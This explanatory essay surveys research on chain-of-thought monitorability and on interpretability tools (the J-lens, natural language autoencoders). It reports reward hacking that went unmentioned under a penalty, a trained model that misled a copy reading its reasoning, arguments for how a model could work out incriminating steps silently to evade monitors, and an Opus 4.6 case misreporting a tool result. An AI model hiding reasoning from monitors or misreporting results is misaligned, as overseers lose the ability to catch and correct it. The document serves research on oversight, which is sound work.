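One monitor receives the prompt and the chain of thought, another receives the prompt and the actions, and a third, the full-context monitor, receives everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. This is partly because Astra writes less. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding lower scores for the full-context monitor "across most output token lengths", so shorter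 output doesn't explain the whole decline.

A third measure, controllability, is how often a model succeeds in shaping its chain of thought as instructed. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of attempts, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. A model with more control over its chain of thought could in principle leave more of its reasoning out, but controllability doesn't measure how often it does so unprompted.

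OpenAI's staff attribute the decline in monitorability mainly to greater intelligence, and not to a change in architecture or to direct training pressure on the text. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the drop is larger than the earlier trend in ability would predict. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), linked better silent reasoning to some architectural changes and to lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before it learns to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

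perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call silent ability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect from both that smarter models will be harder to monitor.

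A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning without writing it down. These models also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation alone can't show which change produces this ability. The direction of the trend is less disputed than its cause. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's own pre-release tests.

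### Reasoning in vectors

All these models still have to turn their work into words whenever they want to feed a finished result back into the first layer. Coconut, which returns the final vector as the next input, avoids this. Another design, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer, sends the activation through the same block of layers several times before the model chooses a token:

h(r+1) = F(h(r)),

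where F is the block and r counts the passes. A block of 20 layers that runs four times gives 80 layers of computation for one word. The intermediate results are vectors, so there is no written step that researchers could delete, rewrite or compare with the computation. They would have to rely on activations alone, as they do when they use the J-lens to follow silent arithmetic.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn's (2026) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* describes the worry that this is a step towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At that depth, a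 model would still need text for long reasoning. The critics mainly worried that OpenAI or a competitor might increase the number of recurrent passes later.

### Google's penalty

Developers can also make a chain of thought less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google posted when it released the model, describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

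Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports results from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The first figure does not mean that the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent. The table shows why, starting from 100 shortcuts and applying Google's two percentages for silent ones, with rounding.

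| | All shortcuts | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 88.8 | 11.2 |
| End, if mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% | 54.5 | 34.6 | 19.8 |
| End, if all shortcuts rose by 26% | 126 | 80.1 | 45.9 |

On the first assumption, the penalty would have nearly halved the shortcuts, which would have been a partial success. The second assumption uses another of Google's figures. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google as reporting that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26 per cent, and as describing the 61 per cent as a fall in terminology. A chain of thought can lose most of its hacking-related words and still mention the shortcut once. The last row is therefore probably closer to the truth. In that row, the model took more shortcuts and about four times as many went unmentioned, although someone who watched only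 the words would have concluded that the problem was going away.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though it rests on one pair of runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well and can produce such a rise without any penalty.

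The percentages also don't measure what happened inside the model. It may have represented the shortcut as a shortcut and left it out of the text, or it may have learned to take the shortcut so routinely that it no longer worked out a plan. Only a study of the activations could distinguish between these possibilities. Silent hacks are also the hardest to count, because nothing in the text helps to find them, so the true share could be higher than 36.4 per cent. It is unknown how far the numbers would apply to a large production model.

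### Why the words changed and the behaviour did not

Suppose the reward is

reward = task score − λ × (1 if the text mentions a shortcut, otherwise 0).

The table uses invented scores and a heavy penalty, λ = 0.5.

| What the model does | Average task score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
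| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The penalty makes honesty score higher than a shortcut the model writes down, but a shortcut it doesn't write down still scores highest. Raising λ changes only the middle row. This effect doesn't require any intent to hide the shortcut. The model's responses vary, some happen to use the shortcut without mentioning it, and training makes those more likely because they score higher.

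The outcome depends on how well the model can take the shortcut without writing out its plan. If leaving out the plan made it fail most of the time, so that the last row scored 0.40, training would favor honest work. This kind of penalty therefore becomes riskier as models get better at reasoning they don't write down.

Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers but subtracted the probability that an untrained copy would reach the right answer after reading its reasoning. The model learned to sometimes state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The trained model used the cue word to find the first answer, while the untrained copy followed the whole text and was misled.

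Grading the chain of thought doesn't always do visible damage. OpenAI reports in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reward function that receives the chain of thought does not necessarily penalize an admission in it, whereas Google's penalty targeted shortcuts directly. This may explain why OpenAI's result differed from Google's, but nobody has tested that explanation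 by varying only the penalty.

Some pressure on the text may even help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without a monitor that the model could learn to fool. They measure this as mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

which is how much the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y. Monitorability improved in all three of the models they had first made harder to monitor. This reward doesn't require the stated reasons to be the real ones, though. A chain that argues for option B and never mentions the professor who suggested it is already very informative about the answer.

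### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

A model may have to write out long reasoning even if it can do some things silently. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, accept that chains of thought may be unfaithful on simple problems, but argue that complex problems often force a model to put its reasoning into words. The filler experiments are compatible with this, because filler produced much smaller gains than written reasoning did on the same problems.

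*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, reports that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad runs and clears 90 per cent of good ones gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything gets zero.

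OpenAI put the argument to a harder test by asking Astra to solve mathematics problems while doing another task, without alerting a monitor. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw the full record detected the extra work every time. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

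*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that limit with a comparison. A conspirator who knows that the police will read his notebook can still use it for train times. Similarly, a model could write out the innocent parts of a long task and work out only the incriminating part silently. The chain of thought would be long, necessary for the task and accurate, but it would leave out the harmful part. A monitor can count on seeing that part only if it is too hard for the model to work out silently, and the measurements of Astra and Mythos suggest that fewer tasks are now that hard.

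## Information that is present in activations but not always used

Researchers can look in a model's activations for a step that its chain of thought leaves out, but finding the step there doesn't show that the model used it. In experiments that Anthropic published in July 2026, researchers could read the word "Spanish" from a model's activations during four kinds of task, but replacing it with "French" changed the results of only two.

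### Two checks on probes

A probe learns from examples, so it can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They then calculated

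selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels.

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy, but the first scores 70 per cent on the random labels and the second scores 92 per cent. Their selectivities are 27 and 5 points. The second probe memorises so well that its 97 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about what the activations encode. Memorising helps here because a word keeps its random label in new sentences, but it could not help in the random-label check in *Reasoning Theater*.

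Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Amnesic Probing*, working with BERT, an early language model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction it relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

h_new = h − (w · h)w.

In "Amnesic Probing" (2021), Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to decode a property from a language model's activations, then removed the direction the classifier used. They trained another classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than guessing. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.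 How well a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

### How the Jacobian lens produces a list of words

Both methods require researchers to choose a property in advance and collect labelled examples, but the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, requires neither. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied their company's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

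They start by asking what the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final residual stream at the same or a later position t′ then changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

The matrix in brackets is called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of the final vector changes as component j of the earlier vector changes. Each prompt has its own Jacobians, which depend partly on what the model is doing with the information in that prompt. To find the effect an activation has in general, the researchers average over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

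J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages, all t and all t′ ≥ t.

If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in nearly every passage, its average effect is close to 2. If it instead raises the score by 2 in half of the passages and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens does not detect it even though it changes the score in every passage.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply the unembedding W_U:

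scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one direction for each token in the vocabulary. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because the last layer sometimes added noise.

The logit lens uses the same formula without J_ℓ. A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. The table compares the three methods on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated middle step was Mars. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last.

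| Lens | What it applies before the unembedding | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" below depth 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to predict the output | "red" from depth 38 onwards |
| J-lens | The average Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the tuned lens's behaviour in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so it learns what usually follows from a concept and can produce the answer directly from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger the processing that leads from the concept to the answer.

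On six sets of prompts with known middle steps, the J-lens ranked those steps higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the tuned lens is trained to do. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, tried a question about spiders on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B. The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

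### Swapping one word for another

To find out whether the model uses a word in the readout, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. Let v_s and v_t be the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French", and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The amounts of each vector in the activation are its coordinates,

c = V⁺h,

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which is needed because the two vectors may overlap. The researchers swap the two entries of c and put the result back:

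h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c).

If the activation has a coordinate of 5 for Spanish and 1 for French, the swap makes them 1 and 5. This subtracts 4v_s, adds 4v_t, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The activation determines the strength of the change, so the researchers don't have to choose it, although they doubled it in some experiments.

### One Spanish passage, four kinds of task

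The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages that never stated which language they were in. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or say whether the passage switched languages. The table shows one Spanish example, with three of the questions that depended on the language. For the language-switch task, they inserted a French sentence into the passage.

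| Task | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes | Yes | Yes |

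Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four kinds of task. The swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or depended on its name, but had little effect on the continuations or on the detection of the inserted sentence. An auditor who saw "Spanish" near the top of a readout therefore couldn't tell from it which of the model's outputs depended on that word.

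The model needs some information about the language to write in Spanish. It seems to get this information from somewhere other than the swapped vectors, just as the toy model's output depended on a copy that the probe didn't read. The experiment doesn't show where the information comes from. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the Spanish words of the passage kept their original activations, and attention could still read from them. The result shows that the model doesn't need the copy of "Spanish" at the question tokens to continue the passage. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't need a J-lens vector at any position.

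### A count that the readout does not show

A second experiment avoided this problem by making swaps at every position. The researchers gave the model a passage with line breaks at a regular width. To continue the passage in the same format, the model must track how many characters fit on a line. The researchers compared this task with two questions about the same count. The swap replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

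| Instruction | Numbers in the readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Same place |
| State the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The same pattern held across eleven passages. The model continued them with suitable line breaks, so it was using information about length, but the J-lens showed almost no numbers while it did so. This is stronger evidence than the unchanged line breaks after the swap, because there is almost nothing to swap when the readout contains no count.

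Numbers appeared in the readout at the most positions with the first-letter question, even though the model never printed a number. To answer, it had to work out the count and then use it in another operation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that information enters this readable form when the model has to report it or combine it with something else, and that the model can do well-practised tasks without it. They cannot predict which tasks will need information in this form.

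The two experiments show two ways to misread a list of words. The task may not depend on a word that appears in the list, as with the swapped copy of "Spanish". The list may also leave out information that the task requires, as it did with the line length.

### When the model does use the word

In other tasks, the words in the readout do affect the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

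They repeated this with 50 questions that each needed an unstated middle step, replacing that step with one chosen at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Such a swap could also succeed by simply inserting the new answer, since the vector for "ant" might already point partly towards "6". To check this, the researchers compared middle-step swaps with direct swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", in different ranges of layers. If both worked by inserting the answer, they should take effect at the same depth. The middle-step swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that later layers used "ant" to work out "6".

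A calculation gives more detailed evidence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced some of these steps:

| Replacement | What the rest of the calculation gives |
|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

In each case, the predicted result became the model's top answer. Putting in 63 led to 70 or 133, depending on which step it replaced, so the swap was not just making the model say a particular number. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition outside the directions that the J-lens reads, so even in this example the readout covers only the later steps of the calculation.

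### The small part that carries most of the effect

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions might work just as well. To compare them, the researchers built a representation of each middle step without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they took the average activation over prompts that implied China in different ways and subtracted the average over all the middle steps:

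p(China) = average h(China implied) − average h(all middle steps).

The researchers then split p into two parts. The first was the combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors, with non-negative coefficients, that came closest to p. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The second part was the remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance of p. They swapped each part separately, using 90 questions.

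| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of p | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with re-entry blocked | 6% |

After the remainder is changed, later layers can compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. For the last row, the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from the normal run. Changing the remainder then altered only 6 per cent of the answers, so most of its effect had depended on this route.

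The comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because the J-lens selects directions by how strongly they affect the output. Similarly, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say in the invited commentary that we should expect such a method to find influential vectors, even if they influence the model in unrelated ways. This selection effect doesn't fully explain the result, because the J-lens finds a vector that disposes the model to say "spider", and its construction doesn't guarantee that later layers will use the same vector to look up how many legs a spider has.

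Removing J-space content harms some tasks much more than others. The researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell nearly to zero, while scores for multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. This supports the idea that written steps can replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

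### Injecting a word for the model to report

Gurnee and colleagues also used J-lens vectors in a version of the concept-injection test. When they injected nothing but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, the model was most likely to name "elephant". That word was already among the top J-lens words while the model was reading the question, so this seemingly random guess may have come from earlier activations.

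They then added the J-lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", across the user's message. In most trials across 100 concepts, the model named the injected word. It did not start talking about lightning earlier in its reply, so the vector did not simply make the model say the word as soon as it could. The researchers measured the answer just as the reply was about to name the thought, so the test shows whether the model could identify the word but is less informative about whether it would have noticed the injection on its own.

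Splitting a concept vector into its J-space part and the remainder gave a clearer result here than it did for middle steps. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's five most likely answers. Swaps of J-lens vectors succeeded in 88 per cent of trials, swaps of the J-space part of a separately built concept vector in 59 per cent, and swaps of the remainder in 5 per cent. All the changes were the same size. When the researchers blocked re-entry into the J-space, swapping the remainder had no effect.

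They also found attention heads that carry the injected word forward. When they switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, reports of the injected word fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce these reports. In ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the other heads.

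### Why the list is not a transcript

Several features of the J-lens and of the model make it misleading to treat the lens's output as a readable inner monologue, though it can look like one.

The first limitation of the J-lens is its vocabulary. It has one vector per token, and many words span several tokens. The lens showed "black" where "blackmail" would have been a better description, and "phot" for "photosynthesis". The researchers partly fixed this by building directions for about 12,700 whole words, using the average activation just before each word would appear. This "template lens" worked better for long words, but sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Butlin and his co-authors add that a vocabulary can have separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", but none for a dog as the one acting or being acted on.

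A readout that lists words also leaves out how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement, a question or a mistaken belief. The words can also stand for a category. When the model had read only "shark" from a list of animals, its readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". After it had read a few more animals, the readout included nearly all 80 on the list, even those it had not yet reached. With a list of unrelated words, the readout included at any one time only about six of those the model had read. In the animal test, the model was probably representing the idea of animals rather than considering 80 separate animals.

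The readouts are also approximate, because J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers with one matrix averaged over unrelated text. The real layers are nonlinear and may treat an activation differently in the prompt under study. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average may be too crude to find it. In the last few layers, the readouts mostly show the word the model is about to produce. Even in the layers between, the researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

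Most of the activation also lies outside the J-space. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, after allowing for what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that the share of variance can differ from the share of information. For example, a component that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 carries one bit, as does one that is equally likely to be 0 or 10, but the second has 100 times the variance. Still, much of what the model computes doesn't appear in the list.

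A word may be in the J-lens readout because the prompt put it there. When the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruit, "orange" appeared in the readout. Mentioning a concept in the prompt had almost as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it. In another test, the researchers told the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python. "Python" rose in the readout, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded. Conversely, sentences in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the readout. The readout can therefore include something the model was only told to imagine and miss a property that the text has.

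### How widely the results hold

A swap is most convincing when the same vector works in many different questions. Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of four questions about France. After the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers.

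Swaps failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the activations. The model may do simple arithmetic on small numbers elsewhere, or its representation of "three" may not align with the J-lens vector for that word. In either case, a failed swap doesn't rule out that the model is using the concept.

Outsiders can build a J-lens for an open model. Nanda did this for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using an early draft that Anthropic had shared. They needed only 25 passages for the average. Their results were mixed:

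| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| English middle steps in other languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising misspelt words | Replicated |
| Changing an item the model has chosen | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Questions with an unstated middle step | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
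| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The list doesn't include the Spanish passages or the line lengths. Nanda says the failures with rhymes and arithmetic could come from errors by his team or from Qwen being weaker than Claude.

The result for unstated middle steps also fits a simpler explanation. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a separate representation that the answer should be a capital city, and get Paris without first identifying France. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because the vectors for France and Paris share the French part. Anthropic found that swapping the middle step in Claude worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. On Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts, and swapping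 the answer was more effective overall. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two real steps.

Even so, he is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. Butlin and his co-authors agree that some of Claude's representations are unusually available for reporting and reasoning, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single system, as the word "workspace" implies. The word comes from a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, though Anthropic says its results do not show whether Claude is conscious.

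Nanda's team also found that what the lens can show depends on the model. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean". Such phrases appeared in the readout when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the team steered against them, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. These findings are preliminary, and Nanda cautions that steering may just have disrupted the model. If Claude represents the same kind of question, an English-based vocabulary may have no single token for it, in which case the J-lens would not show it as one item.

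Nanda says the J-lens takes fewer resources to build than sparse autoencoders but covers fewer concepts. He expects it to help most at the start of an investigation, when researchers can use it to find explanations that nobody had considered. He also expects many false positives, and would want other evidence before accepting any explanation drawn from a list of words.

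## Translating activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce sentences, which can express how concepts are related, unlike the J-lens's lists of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also released NLAs for several open models, and outsiders have since tested those NLAs.

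### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model being studied (the target model). The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, which the researchers call an explanation. The activation reconstructor turns that text back into an activation without receiving the original, so the text has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, whose embedding they replace with h multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time. It does not receive the text that the target model was processing.

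The reconstructor keeps only the first ℓ layers of its copy. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training tries to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the components. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

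where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always giving the average produced an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

### Training the two parts

Unmodified copies of the target model make poor starting points. A verbalizer that starts as one has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

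The next stage was reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If four explanations have errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the average is 0.30, so training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the new explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the supervised stage.

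The FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of training on 16 high-end chips raised it from 0.38 to 0.71.

The loss does not require the explanations to be readable or true. Their readable style comes mainly from the supervised stage. For that stage, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to pick out the features a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what it must be "thinking about" when the text broke off. Opus 4.5 had only the text, so its summaries were guesses about another model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They also observed that the summaries' style persisted through later training.

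An explanation that reads like an inner monologue is therefore partly an imitation of what Opus 4.5 imagined. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and its description of the training omits these summaries.

During the later training, the explanations became more informative on five tests with known answers as the FVE rose, although some gains were small. In one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The tests show that training improved the NLAs, but not that an NLA is needed to get the answers, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five.

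### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of the first line, and the researchers wanted to know whether an NLA would show the same in Opus 4.6.

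The explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit many times, often as a likely ending. It never plainly described a plan, so the researchers inferred one from the repetition. It also included a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt.

To test their inference, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

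v = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).

They then steered the model at the line break only:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, so α sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50 per cent. Some failures were odd, such as a line that ended with a note about its humorous intent.

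A random disturbance would rarely make a model write "mouse", so the edit produced a direction with a predictable effect. But a vector built from text full of mice might promote the word "mouse" in any context, whether or not the model had a plan. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and consider another experiment stronger because the words they edited were not part of the answer. In that experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations, and the model switched from even to odd numbers.

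### An answer of 491 and a tool result of 492

Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's testers noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. In one example, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to its system prompt, the user could not see the tool's output, and the model was to report results accurately.

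The log shows that the model correctly answered 491 but misreported the tool's result, which was 492. It does not show where 491 came from. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later went back to this stored answer. An attribution graph, used to check this, showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem. The final answer drew partly on the tool's 492, but more strongly on this early result.

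Some explanations also mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The graph supports their account of where the number came from, but their conclusion about deception rests on much weaker evidence, the timing of a few words in the explanations.

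Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later reviewed this case, the couplet and two others in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA paper. When the team described each behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause, it could guess the cause the NLA had suggested. The NLA's explanations may still have helped the researchers choose between several plausible causes, but these cases don't show that an NLA can find a cause nobody would have thought of.

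### Which details to believe

False claims like the white jacket are common. To measure how common, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in its explanations against the text. The explanations contained false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training.

Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For example, the explanation for a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty correctly gave the subject but also named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most of the false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

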